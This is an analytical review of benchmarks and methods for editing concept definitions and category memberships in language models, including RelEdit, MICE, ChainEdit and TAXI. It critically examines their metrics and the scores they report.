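If an editor changes the definition of "island" to "athlete who plays American football", a model that used the new definition would answer that Saba Island is not an island, that football players are islands, and that islands are living things, not places. ConceptEdit tests only whether the model stops counting old instances as members of the concept. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that also tests the other consequences. Its data match ConceptEdit's in size and construction, with an intra and an inter replacement definition for each of 452 concepts.

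### Five tests of one edit

The island edit is an inter edit from the benchmark. These are its test questions, lightly reworded:

| Test | Question to the edited model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instance Change | Does Saba Island belong to the category island? | no |
| Portability | Does Adam Bisnowaty (a football player) belong to the category island? | yes |
| Instance Locality | Does Salyut 6 belong to the category space station? | same as before the edit |
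| Alignment Belong | Does island belong to the superclass species? | yes |
| Alignment Compare | Do island and American football player belong to the same superclass? | yes |

As in ConceptEdit, the superclass is the topmost class in the tree, which for athletes is "species".

The formulas for the first three tests use a function $G$, which is 1 if the model answers that an instance belongs to a concept and 0 if it answers that it does not. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta_e$ for the edited ones and $C^*$ for the redefined concept, they are

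$$\text{Instance Change} = 1 - G_{\theta_e}(C^*, t)$$

$$\text{Portability} = G_{\theta_e}(C^*, t^*)$$

$$\text{Instance Locality} = \text{XNOR}\big(G_{\theta}(C, t),\ G_{\theta_e}(C, t)\big)$$

In the first formula, $t$ is an old instance, and in the second, $t^*$ is an instance that fits the new definition. The third uses a concept and an instance unrelated to the edit. XNOR is 1 when the two answers match.

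*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "portability" for the transfer of an edited fact to any related content. Most editors did poorly on it, although ROME, MEMIT and an in-context editor scored above 50% on questions that needed one extra step of reasoning. RelEdit uses the term more narrowly, to refer only to new instances.

Alignment Belong tests whether the edited model places the concept under the superclass that goes with its new definition. It measures change only for inter edits, because an intra edit leaves the superclass the same. The right answer after an intra edit is yes, as it was before, so a model unaffected by the edit could score perfectly.

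Alignment Compare tests whether the concept shares a superclass with its new siblings, the classes already under that superclass. Niu and colleagues use it only for inter edits, and their account of it is inconsistent. They describe old siblings that no longer share a superclass, which would make "no" the right answer, but their worked example pairs "island" with its new sibling. Their formula is effectively the one for Alignment Belong. The scores are consistent with "yes" being correct, because the editors that change a model least score lowest.

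Niu and colleagues open their paper with a milder edit, to the definition of "gender". The old definition is a binary classification by biological sex, and the new one is a personal identity that involves both psychological behaviour and biological sex. The new definition adds "non-binary" as an instance, but male and female remain genders, so Instance Change would mark correct answers about them as failures. RelEdit avoids this problem by using only replacement definitions unrelated to the concept's name, and a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked that they were unrelated. The benchmark therefore measures wholesale replacement and has little bearing on revisions like the 2006 redefinition of "planet", which kept eight of the nine planets.

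### What happens to the instances

Niu and colleagues ran five editors, one edit at a time, on the four model families from ConceptEdit. They capped weight changes in fine-tuning, so its reliability is much lower than in ConceptEdit. MEND is new to this kind of test, and they trained its editor network on a separate set of concept edits. All scores in the table are for intra edits except those in the last column.

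| Model | Editor | Reliability | Instance Change | Portability | Instance Locality | Portability (inter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 25.55 | 15.71 | 83.85 | 85.40 | 85.40 |
| | MEND | 89.77 | 0.22 | 98.23 | 98.67 | 98.23 |
| | ROME | 86.47 | 23.23 | 75.22 | 87.39 | 82.08 |
| | MEMIT | 43.98 | 3.10 | 94.25 | 99.56 | 94.47 |
| | In-context | 88.26 | 4.65 | 94.69 | 48.01 | 96.90 |
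| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 56.19 | 19.25 | 68.14 | 65.93 | 71.90 |
| | MEND | 49.42 | 32.52 | 28.98 | 80.31 | 23.67 |
| | ROME | 99.20 | 32.74 | 57.52 | 83.19 | 55.53 |
| | MEMIT | 99.83 | 31.64 | 17.92 | 99.56 | 11.95 |
| | In-context | 88.41 | 0.44 | 95.58 | 87.17 | 96.46 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 47.02 | 15.93 | 11.06 | 90.49 | 4.20 |
| | MEND | 93.17 | 14.38 | 11.50 | 89.82 | 3.76 |
| | ROME | 99.66 | 40.71 | 19.47 | 92.70 | 11.95 |
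| | MEMIT | 96.86 | 34.07 | 25.66 | 91.15 | 20.35 |
| | In-context | 89.35 | 6.86 | 38.50 | 89.82 | 30.31 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 36.12 | 0.00 | 50.66 | 100.00 | 35.84 |
| | MEND | 92.94 | 0.22 | 56.64 | 99.56 | 42.92 |
| | ROME | 96.47 | 10.62 | 78.32 | 99.56 | 70.58 |
| | MEMIT | 95.35 | 16.59 | 65.04 | 99.56 | 61.50 |
| | In-context | 90.22 | 0.44 | 94.25 | 94.69 | 92.48 |

On LLaMA-2, ROME reaches a reliability of 99.66. The edited model drops 41% of the old instances but accepts only 19% of the new ones. In-context editing has the opposite profile, dropping 7% of the old instances and accepting 39% of the new. No editor gets even half of the instances right on either test. (The two scores need reading together, since a model that answered yes to every membership question would get 100 on Portability and 0 on Instance Change.)

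On LLaMA-2, MEND's reliability is about twice that of fine-tuning (93 against 47), yet the two editors score within two points of each other on Instance Change, Portability and Instance Locality. Learning the new definition more reliably had almost no effect on how the model sorts instances.

The table has no row for unedited models, which makes the Portability scores hard to judge. The closest thing to a baseline is fine-tuned Mistral. Its reliability is only 36, it dropped no old instances, and none of its answers about unrelated instances changed, so the edit can hardly have affected it. Yet its Portability is 51 for intra edits and 36 for inter edits. An unedited Mistral would probably also accept many football players as islands. If so, the edit accounts for closer to 28 of ROME's 78 points than to all 78.

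Instance Change has a similar problem on GPT-J. For ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing, RelEdit's reliability scores match those that Wang and colleagues published to two decimal places, but its Instance Change scores are 18.6 points higher in all six comparisons, a difference of 84 out of 452 instances. GPT-J probably placed those 84 instances outside the concept before any edit. ConceptEdit scores such an instance 0 if it stays outside, but RelEdit's formula uses only the answer after the edit and scores it 1. Niu and colleagues describe a filter that should have removed such instances. If this explanation is right, ROME's score of 32.74 on GPT-J includes 84 instances that the edit did not change, and its actual effect is the 14.16 reported in ConceptEdit.

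Instance Locality scores are mostly above 80. The lowest is 48, for in-context editing on GPT2-XL, where putting a new definition of one concept in the prompt changes about half of the answers about unrelated instances. GPT2-XL is the smallest of the four models, and in-context editing scores 87 or more on the other three.

Niu and colleagues also graded the definitions that LLaMA-2 writes after editing. They conclude that models with strong instance scores tend to capture the new meaning better. ConceptEdit's results fit this conclusion poorly, because fine-tuning was the best method there at producing new definitions but changed the category membership of almost no instances.

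### Superclasses and siblings

These are the concept-level scores for the same edits:

| Model | Editor | Alignment Belong (intra) | Alignment Belong (inter) | Alignment Compare (inter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 72.12 | 67.26 | 46.46 |
| | MEND | 93.81 | 95.58 | 67.70 |
| | ROME | 76.77 | 81.64 | 55.31 |
| | MEMIT | 91.15 | 93.14 | 57.08 |
| | In-context | 76.55 | 74.34 | 87.39 |
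| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 69.03 | 72.12 | 67.48 |
| | MEND | 38.72 | 33.85 | 18.58 |
| | ROME | 48.67 | 47.79 | 42.04 |
| | MEMIT | 38.94 | 32.52 | 18.36 |
| | In-context | 85.40 | 78.98 | 91.59 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 49.78 | 30.53 | 8.85 |
| | MEND | 52.21 | 31.64 | 9.73 |
| | ROME | 65.27 | 49.34 | 32.30 |
| | MEMIT | 64.82 | 51.77 | 29.65 |
| | In-context | 84.51 | 79.42 | 93.36 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 91.37 | 64.16 | 9.51 |
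| | MEND | 93.14 | 68.36 | 13.72 |
| | ROME | 95.58 | 89.82 | 65.27 |
| | MEMIT | 87.17 | 74.78 | 36.28 |
| | In-context | 88.50 | 77.65 | 95.13 |

Niu and colleagues highlight the gap between intra and inter edits on Mistral. Averaged over MEND, ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing, Alignment Belong is 91.10 for intra edits and 77.65 for inter edits. They argue that a model already represents two concepts from the same superclass close together, so a change to one spreads naturally to what surrounds it, while an inter edit needs associations the model lacks.

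A simpler explanation is that the right answer changes only for inter edits, so intra edits are easier whatever the model's internal structure. Fine-tuned Mistral, which the edits barely affected, scores 91.37 on the intra version, slightly above the average for the four editors that changed the model more. The inter figure of 77.65 is more informative, but it should be compared with fine-tuned Mistral's 64.16. Average instance scores show a smaller gap on Portability (about 74 against 67) and none on Instance Change (about 7 in both settings). On GPT2-XL, three of the five editors score higher on Alignment Belong after inter edits than after intra edits.

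The editors differ most on Alignment Compare. In-context editing scores between 87 and 95 on every model, while MEND gets 10 on LLaMA-2 and 14 on Mistral. ROME is the best weight editor on those two models, at 32 and 65. In-context editing has an advantage here that may have little to do with reasoning about superclasses. The prompt contains the line "Definition of island: athlete who plays American football", and the question that follows mentions both "island" and "American football player", so a model could answer yes because the same words appear in both.

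In the main text, Niu and colleagues write that larger models cope better with these consequences. An experiment in their appendix, with several sizes of LLaMA-2, Baichuan2 and Qwen2, shows the opposite for superclasses. Under in-context editing, Alignment Belong for intra edits falls from 84.51 to 58.63 between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2, from 96.90 to 37.61 between the same sizes of Baichuan2, and from 95.13 to 56.19 between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2. Niu and colleagues acknowledge the drop in the appendix and suggest that larger models hold more kinds of relation, which makes a thorough update harder. Small models may also answer yes more readily. Baichuan2's other scores fit this, since from 7B to 13B its Portability falls from 73 to 31 and its Instance Change rises from 5 to 34.

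### An external memory of definitions

Niu and colleagues propose a more elaborate form of in-context editing, MICE, which stores the edited definitions outside the model and makes the model check its own definitions against them. The memory holds one sentence per edited concept, and a retrieval model finds the entry whose concept name is closest to a query. Their example is the question "Whether Gender belongs to the category Psychology?", after an edit to "gender":

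1. The model picks out the concepts in the question, "gender" and "psychology", and turns each into a subquestion, such as "What is the definition of Gender?"
2. It answers each subquestion from its weights. For "gender" it gives the old definition, a binary classification by biological sex. For "psychology" it gives the scientific study of mind and behaviour.
3. For each answer, the retrieval model fetches the nearest entry in the memory, and a prompt directs the language model to check whether the two contradict each other. The stored definition of "gender" contradicts the old one and replaces it. No edit concerns "psychology", so that answer stays.
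4. The model receives both definitions together with the original question and answers yes.

The answer in step 4 is doubtful. Psychology is a field of study, and a personal identity is not one, even if psychologists study it. A careful reader of the two definitions might well answer no. The example seems to reward the model for detecting that the definitions share a topic.

MICE improves on plain in-context editing for every model in the intra setting. Each cell below gives the plain score first and MICE's score second:

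| Model | Instance Change | Portability | Instance Locality | Alignment Belong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 4.65 → 18.32 | 94.69 → 96.86 | 48.01 → 65.42 | 76.55 → 94.63 |
| GPT-J | 0.44 → 17.38 | 95.58 → 97.74 | 87.17 → 94.15 | 85.40 → 88.49 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.86 → 18.32 | 38.50 → 45.58 | 89.82 → 93.15 | 84.51 → 86.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.44 → 6.23 | 94.25 → 95.52 | 94.69 → 100.0 | 88.50 → 90.68 |

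MICE improves most on Instance Change, where plain in-context editing is weakest. It still leaves more than 80% of the old instances in place, and ROME drops more of them on all four models. Given the problem with GPT-J's instances, MICE's score of 17.38 on that model may be no better than an unedited GPT-J's. For inter edits, MICE scores slightly lower than the plain prompt on Alignment Belong for LLaMA-2 (75.32 against 79.42) and Mistral (76.02 against 77.65).

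Small differences between MICE and the other editors may not mean much. The other editors' instance and concept scores are all whole multiples of 1/452, as expected with one question per concept. Most of MICE's scores are not, so Niu and colleagues must have calculated them differently, perhaps using other questions or averaging several runs.

MICE also relies on the model to split up the question, state its own definitions and spot contradictions. Its design follows MeLLo, an earlier method for editing facts that stores the edits in an external memory. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) tested MeLLo on a benchmark of 11,924 complex questions about edited facts. MeLLo's accuracy was 39.47 with GPT-4o-mini and 3.83 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The questions differ from RelEdit's, but the result suggests that this type of method can fail when the model is too weak to carry out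 the steps.

### Editing the consequences too

If a model does not work out the consequences of a new definition, an editor could write some of them into the weights directly. Niu and colleagues tried this with MEMIT on LLaMA-2. They gave a language model the new definition and asked it to name the concept described, then list instances of that concept. For the island edit, the concept would be "American football player" and the instances would be players. They added three or five such edits to the original and applied them all together.

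The extra edits raised Instance Change and Portability, especially for inter edits, and five extra edits raised them slightly more than three did. Alignment Compare fell slightly. Niu and colleagues show these results only in a bar chart. The rise in Portability is the least surprising, because the extra edits are about the kind of instance that Portability tests. The rise in Instance Change is harder to explain, since nothing in the batch mentions the old instances. The fall in Alignment Compare suggests that teaching a model about more instances does not teach it where the concept sits in the hierarchy.

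A few generated instances cover only a small part of what a definition implies. For facts, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, developed a more systematic method that derives the consequences by rule. Their standard example is a change to a child's father:

1. **Finding rules.** For each relation, such as "father", Dong and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 pairs from Wikidata and looked for other paths that frequently connect the same two entities. Someone's mother, for instance, is often their father's spouse. This gave 3,120 candidate rules.
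2. **Checking them with the model.** They rewrote each rule as a sentence and had the language model rate it on a five-point scale from true to false, with an option for uncertain. They kept rules that the model rated "true" or "usually true", and made a further selection by hand.
3. **Applying them to an edit.** When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the rule gives a new fact with a gap in it: Alice's mother is Carol's spouse. The model fills the gap by completing "The spouse of Carol is", for example with "Mary".
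4. **Editing everything together.** The editor then writes both facts into the weights, that Alice's father is Carol and that her mother is Mary.

RippleEdits is a benchmark for the side effects and consequences of fact edits. Its logical generalization score measures how many logically implied facts the edited model gets right. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, ChainEdit raised this score from 18.6 to 58.7. The low starting score is typical, as *SUIT* (2025) reports 18.8 for MEMIT and 21.0 for AlphaEdit on 100 edits from the same part of the benchmark.

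Reliability fell from 99.8 to 90.0, which Dong and colleagues trace to the way MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject. MEMIT uses the subject's name to identify what to change, so edits to "Alice's father" and "Alice's mother" assign two different values to the same key. With MEMIT-Merge, a variant that handles such cases, reliability stayed at 98.2 and logical generalization reached 61.5. The same conflict would probably arise for concepts if a batch gave "island" both a new definition and a new superclass. Edits to individual football players would not conflict with each other.

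Dong and colleagues also tested why the unaided editors fail, using three modified versions of the benchmark. One keeps only questions whose intermediate facts the model already knows, one replaces the intermediate facts with the model's own versions, and one states those facts in the prompt. These are the logical generalization scores for MEMIT-Merge on Llama-3-8B:

| Version of the benchmark | Without ChainEdit | With ChainEdit |
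|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 | 61.5 |
| Only questions the model has the facts for | 19.5 | 71.0 |
| Model's own intermediate facts | 19.6 | 65.8 |
| Intermediate facts in the prompt | 33.1 | 67.6 |

Missing knowledge therefore explains little of the failure. The unaided model gets about a fifth of the implied facts right even when it can recall every intermediate fact, and only a third when it is given those facts. This matches RelEdit's results on LLaMA-2, where a model that can reproduce the new definition of "island" mostly fails to apply it to football players. Niu and colleagues had already removed any players that the model did not class as football players before the edit.

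Applying ChainEdit's approach to definitions would be difficult. Its rules link one named entity to another through fixed relations, while a definition is free text that has to be compared with every candidate instance. A concept may have a few instances, like "planet", or thousands, like "island", and each might need its own edit. Dong and colleagues warn that even for facts, the number of edits could grow exponentially as rules accumulate. Some consequences are also ambiguous. If Alice becomes Carol's sister, either Alice's father must change to Carol's or Carol's to Alice's, and no rule can decide which. Niu and colleagues met the same problem with parts and wholes, and left out questions such as how a new definition of "wheel" should affect the definition of "car" because there is no accepted answer.

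The method is still in use for facts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses ChainEdit's rules to build the set of facts that should change along with an edit, such as who the First Lady is when the president changes.

### Edits at different levels of a hierarchy

A definition edit can also go wrong by changing too much. Luo and colleagues studied how far edits spread in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, which removes information from a model. In their version of unlearning, the model learns the updated fact in place of the old one.

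Luo and colleagues edit facts arranged in a hierarchy, not definitions. For each of four subjects (biology, economics, history and physics), GPT-4o generated a graph of related information and sorted it into three levels. For the fact that scientists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, the root level has broad questions, such as what the double helix is. The intermediate level has questions about its role in genetics, and the leaf level has specific ones, such as its effect on forensic science. An edit might change the date of the discovery to 1955. Luo and colleagues then test the model with four-option multiple-choice questions. They call it over-spreading when the edit also changes something it should not, such as the date of a discovery about RNA.

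They mainly conclude that editing spreads changes too far, whereas unlearning tends not to reach related facts that should change. GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers. Over-spreading accounted for 35% of the failures with editing and 15% with unlearning, while failure to remove the old fact accounted for 20% with editing and 35% with unlearning. Contradictions, such as giving both 1953 and 1955, accounted for 30% with editing and 12% with unlearning. Across all failure types, the editing percentages add up to 130, so one answer can evidently count as several kinds of failure.

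The paper is inconsistent about where over-spreading is worst. The introduction places it "especially at higher nodes", which would make edits to broad concepts the riskiest, but the results section places it in the lower levels of the hierarchy. The measure does not resolve this. Luo and colleagues define over-spreading as the average change in the model's answers to related questions, but in practice they use the error rate on multi-hop questions, which need several steps of reasoning. The right answers to those questions are supposed to change after an edit, so an edit that failed to spread at all would also produce errors, and the measure would count them as over-spreading.

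Their accuracy tables give the share of questions that the edited model answers correctly at each level. The figures below are averages over the four subjects, calculated from those tables. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Editor and model | Training examples | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-8B | 1,000 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3-70B | 1,000 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 33.3 |
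| MEND | 1,000 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| MEND | 10,000 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 34.7 |

Luo and colleagues write that leaf edits can reach near-perfect accuracy with few examples, while root edits have a lower ceiling. MEND does score higher on leaf edits, especially after 10,000 examples, but its scores are far from perfect. AlphaEdit does not score higher on leaf edits, and on the 8B model its scores are below chance at every level, probably because the model often still picks the old answer. AlphaEdit's individual scores are all multiples of 1/24, so each seems to come from only 24 questions, and differences of a few points between levels could easily be noise.

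Questions from other subjects give the clearest evidence of unwanted spread. After 100 root-level examples in biology, LLaMA-3.2-3B's accuracy on those questions fell from 59% to 23%, no better than guessing. LLaMA-3-70B, given the same number of examples, stayed at 81%. Model size mattered far more here than the level of the edit, since leaf-level edits in biology also lowered the 3B model's accuracy to about 24%.

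## Moving a thing into another category

ConceptEdit and RelEdit redefine a category and then test which things the edited model puts in it. A membership edit instead moves one member to another category without changing the definitions. If an edit makes a model classify cobras as a kind of dog, the model should also answer that cobras bark and like to fetch, although the edit mentions neither.

Powell and colleagues built TAXI, short for taxonomic inference, to test whether editing a model to move a thing into another category also changes the properties the model assigns to it. They were partly responding to Pinter and Elhadad (2023), who compared model editing to emptying the ocean with a spoon because a model holds too many facts to correct one by one. If properties changed with the category, one edit could correct ten facts.

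Powell and colleagues wrote the benchmark by hand, choosing everyday things whose properties are easy to guess. It has 41 categories in six groups: animals, plants, foods, drinks, instruments and vehicles. Each category has two common subjects and two rare ones. For dogs, the common ones are the Labrador and the Chihuahua, and the rare ones are the Pekingese and the Bichon Frise. The edits move each of the 164 subjects into every other category in its own group, so a cobra, for example, can become a dog. This gives 976 edits, of which 224 come from moving each of the 32 animals into seven new categories.

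The categories have 183 distinct properties between them. Of the 11,120 multiple-choice questions, 9,168 are about properties and 1,952 are about the new category. Each edit has two category questions, one forward ("A Labrador is a type of", where the right answer is now "cow") and one in reverse ("One type of cow is a", where the right answer is now "Labrador"). If the property questions are also split evenly between forward and reverse, each edit has four or five forward ones.

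### A cobra becomes a dog

Powell and colleagues sort the properties by comparing the lists for the two categories. If $p^c$ is the list for the old category and $p^{c^*}$ the list for the new one, then

$$\text{should change} = p^{c^*} \setminus p^c \qquad \text{should stay} = p^{c^*} \cap p^c$$

Property consistency is the model's accuracy on the properties that should change, and invariance is its accuracy on those that should stay. Here is the sorting for the cobra, next to a Siamese cat that also becomes a dog:

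| | Cobra becomes a dog | Siamese becomes a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | born in a litter, has fur, is domesticated, has four legs, kept as a pet, likes to fetch, barks, walks, baby is a puppy, is a mammal | likes to fetch, barks, baby is a puppy, is a mammal |
| Should stay | none | born in a litter, has fur, is domesticated, has four legs, kept as a pet, walks |

Snakes and dogs share no properties on these lists, so the cobra edit tests only consistency. If the edit made the cobra a fish instead, it would keep four properties, because snakes and fish both hatch from eggs, have scales, have no legs and are wild.

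For the Siamese edit, one question is "A sound a Siamese makes is", with the options bark, chirp, meow and moo. The wrong options always include the old category's property and two to four random ones. The model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. For the cobra, "hiss" would replace "meow". Properties that only the old category has, such as slithering, can appear only as wrong options.

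The lists have gaps. "Is a mammal" appears under dogs and cows but not under cats, so if the questions follow the lists, being a mammal counts as a property a Siamese gains when it is reclassified as a dog. An unedited model would get that question right, which would make its consistency look a little better than it should.

### Results on Llama-2 7B

Powell and colleagues tested fine-tuning, ROME and in-context editing (with the "Imagine" prompt), mostly with default settings. The results below are proportions of correct answers to forward questions. Edit success is the share of edits after which the model ranks the new category above the other options.

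| | Edit success | Invariance | Consistency | Consistency, common subjects | Consistency, rare subjects | All properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | .03 | .78 | .14 | .13 | .15 | .24 |
| Fine-tuning | .98 | .73 | .23 | .22 | .25 | .31 |
| ROME | .78 | .76 | .43 | .40 | .45 | .48 |
| In-context | 1.0 | .91 | .47 | .47 | .48 | .55 |
| People | – | .91 | .86 | .86 | .87 | .87 |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always names the new category but gets only 23% of the changed properties right. Powell and colleagues call this no better than chance, which is about 25% with four options and lower with more options. The unedited model scores 14%, below chance, because the old category's property is always among the options and is usually the one it prefers. The nine-point gain could therefore come from learning about the new category or from a weaker preference for the old one.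 Invariance falls by five points, so fine-tuning did weaken some of the model's correct associations.

ROME does much better on consistency even though 22% of its edits fail outright. Powell and colleagues suggest that tuning its settings might help. Its penalty against essence drift may also cause some of the failures. Suppose that the failed edits left the model as it was, with a consistency of .14. The successful edits would then average $x$, where

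$$0.78x + 0.22 \times 0.14 = 0.43, \qquad x \approx 0.51$$

That is slightly above in-context editing, which had no failed edits. ROME may do well here partly because every forward question names the subject, which is where a ROME edit takes effect. Even so, about half of the changed properties would be wrong.

The invariance scores are less impressive than they look, because the edit doesn't change the right answers and the unedited model already gives 78% of them. In-context editing is the only method that improves on that score. Naming a category that has the property probably helps the model recall the property.

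The test puts little weight on invariance. The overall property scores are weighted averages of the other two scores, and the reported numbers match only if about one property question in six concerns a property that should stay the same. The overall score therefore overstates the editors' performance only slightly.

Consistency is about the same for all six groups, from animals to vehicles.

### Common and rare subjects

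Powell and colleagues report that rare subjects are easier to edit. They confirmed which subjects were rare using search data and a count of names in Dolma, a text collection of three trillion tokens, where the common subjects appear about ten times as often as the rare ones. The effect on consistency is small. Rare subjects score five points higher with ROME, three with fine-tuning and one with in-context editing, but they already score two points higher in the unedited model.

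It is still plausible that familiar things are harder to move into another category. Models are trained on much more text about Labradors than about Pekingese, and an edit has to override what they learned from it. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, found something similar inside GPT-2. They used HierarchyData, a set of 198 membership edits such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". They extracted a circuit, a subset of the model's weights that can perform a task without the rest, and then fine-tuned either the circuit or the remaining weights. Circuits containing half of the weights predicted the true category better before the edit than the other half did, and were harder to edit. A circuit of 5% of the weights was even harder to edit. The whole model was the easiest to edit, so resistance to editing in one part does not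 translate directly into resistance in the whole model.

HierarchyData also contains edits higher up the hierarchy, such as one that makes a cat a plant. TAXI has no edits of this kind, since its subjects never leave their group. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024), Ge and colleagues introduced HierarchyData and found that facts about abstract classes were more perplexing to the models than facts about specific ones. They measured only the probability of the new category and did not test whether the model's answers about the subject's properties also changed, such as whether it would say that a British Shorthair reclassified as a dog barks.

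### Reversed questions

The reversed questions give a very different ranking. After fine-tuning, the model picks the subject as an example of its new category in 5% of cases, and after ROME in 10%. Consistency is .04 and .10, respectively. These scores are below chance, so the model still prefers other answers. Powell and colleagues expected this failure because these edits take effect only when the subject's name comes before the answer, and in a reversed question the name is the answer.

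In-context editing scores a perfect 1.0 on every reversed measure. Powell and colleagues distrust this result, probably rightly, because the prompt mentions the Labrador and language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. The model may therefore choose "Labrador" without using the new category. Powell and colleagues also point out that a perfect score is higher than people's scores on the forward questions. They suspect that reversed questions partly explain why in-context editing did well on RippleEdits, the benchmark of side effects that Dong and colleagues used for ChainEdit.

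### The human comparison

Powell and colleagues recruited 19 people in the United States through an online platform and paid them $2.25 each to answer 100 questions, which took about ten minutes. One question began "Imagine that a Martin D-28 is a kind of trumpet", and participants had to choose whether a Martin D-28, which is really a guitar, has three valves, 17 pads, six strings or 88 keys.

People chose the expected answer in 86.8% of trials, and the best participant did so in 95 out of 100. Participants' consistency was .86, almost twice that of in-context editing. This is good evidence that people can work out the answers from the new category alone. The realistic maximum is a little below 100%, since some of the remaining 13% probably reflects debatable questions and not only careless answers.

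The TAXI study with human participants is weaker evidence about how people change their minds. Powell and colleagues motivate TAXI with psychological research on real changes of belief, such as a study in which people who learned about the dangers of measles came to see vaccines as safer. The TAXI participants reasoned about each supposition for a few seconds before moving on to the next. They did not come to believe that a guitar was a trumpet, and reasoning from a supposition is much easier than revising a belief and everything connected to it.

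The closest comparison is therefore with in-context editing, which uses the same "Imagine" wording and also changes nothing permanently. The comparison is still not quite even. The instructions to participants explained that a thing inherits the properties of its category, and gave the example that if a parrot is a kind of fish, it has scales and swims in the water. The model's prompt, as Powell and colleagues describe it, contained only the supposition. With the full instructions, the model might close part of the 39-point gap. Powell and colleagues also tested only one model, Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023.

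Fine-tuning and ROME write the new category into the model's weights as a plain fact, which makes their task different from the participants' task. A low score for either method could mean that the model cannot draw the inference or that the edit did not provide the information required to draw it. The human study cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Kinds and individuals

Every subject in TAXI is a kind of thing, such as a breed, a drink or a model of guitar. The instances in ConceptEdit are mostly individuals, such as Victoria University Press and Earle Wheeler, who served in the military. Category membership works somewhat differently for kinds, because a kind has members of its own. If an edit makes the Labrador a kind of cat, every individual Labrador should become a cat too, but TAXI has no questions about individual Labradors.

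TAXI also does not show whether an individual picks up the properties of a new category. If an editor made a model classify Victoria University Press as a law firm, the model should answer that the press employs lawyers and has clients. An individual also has many properties that come from its history rather than its category, such as the city where it was founded, and the edit should not change them. For a breed, almost everything that TAXI tests comes from the category.

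Kinds are probably the easier case. The properties of dogs are widely known and appear in many texts, and TAXI deliberately avoids obscure facts in its questions. The model would have less knowledge to draw on after an edit to a little-known organisation.

### Similarity and inheritance

Two studies of unedited models suggest why properties lag behind the category. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) examines property inheritance, in which a new property of a broad category such as birds passes to a narrower one such as sparrows. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this with a stored taxonomy or by judging similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues found that language models use both, in that they pass on a property most readily when the two categories are taxonomically related and very similar.

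A membership edit that reclassifies a cobra as a dog adds only an association between "cobra" and "dog". Everything else the model learned about cobras still resembles what it learned about snakes. On this view, moves between similar categories should have higher consistency than moves between distant ones, so reclassifying a Siamese cat as a dog should give more consistent results than reclassifying a cobra as one. TAXI contains both kinds of move, but Powell and colleagues break down consistency by group and not by pair of categories, so their published figures do not show whether this is true.

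*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies training with a small artificial world of made-up words. Each training sentence links an entity to one property, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence mentions a category, so categories exist only as patterns of shared properties. In a taxonomy with three levels, siblings share six properties, entities whose closest common ancestor is at the middle level share four, and the most distant pairs share two. The experiment then gives one entity a new property and measures the probability the model assigns to that property for the entity's sibling, compared with properties that belong to entities elsewhere in the tree.

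An editor in TAXI changes a thing's category label but none of its properties. If a real model's sense of what a dog is consists largely of shared properties, one sentence about a cobra would leave most of it unchanged. Real training text does contain category names, so an artificial case without them is extreme.

### Layered Distillation

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hierarchical Knowledge Editing for LLMs*, edit a concept's definition rather than an instance's category. They use ConceptEdit's data and try to control how each edit affects the concept's instances. In their example, an editor changes the definition of "feline" to a winged animal. Tigers have no wings, so a tiger should not count as a feline under the new definition.

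The method first edits the definition with ROME or MEMIT. It then applies Layered Distillation, which updates the edited layers again to reduce the mean squared difference between them and the original layers. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, but here the edited layers are trained to imitate their original versions. Updating only the layers that the editor changed keeps the amount of computation low.

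Zhang and colleagues measure the result with a score called Instance Retention:

$$\text{IR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\Big[G(i, C^*) + \big|H(i, C) - H(i, C^*)\big|\Big]$$

$G(i, C^*)$ is 1 if the model counts instance $i$ as a member of the redefined concept, and $H$ is 1 if the model cannot tell whether the instance belongs. The name Instance Retention is misleading, because a model scores 0 if it keeps every tiger among the felines and 100% if it drops them all. Apart from the penalty for new uncertainty, the metric is the same as Instance Change, and the two give similar scores. For ROME on GPT2-XL with intra edits, Instance Retention is 21.75, and Wang and colleagues reported an Instance Change of 23.01.

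The table gives the scores without Layered Distillation first and with it second. Reliability is for the intra edits.

| Model | Editor | Reliability | Instance Retention (intra) | Instance Retention (inter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | ROME | 86.45 → 85.06 | 21.75 → 25.12 | 20.22 → 25.31 |
| | MEMIT | 43.97 → 45.74 | 2.70 → 6.03 | 3.34 → 5.42 |
| TinyLlama | ROME | 97.55 → 95.56 | 18.84 → 24.71 | 21.52 → 25.30 |
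| | MEMIT | 93.94 → 93.76 | 16.99 → 18.75 | 16.90 → 18.63 |

All eight Instance Retention scores rise, by 1.7 to 5.9 points, and reliability barely drops. On TinyLlama, the gains are larger for ROME than for MEMIT, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to MEMIT spreading its edits over several layers. Even in the best result, about three quarters of the old instances remain in the redefined concept.

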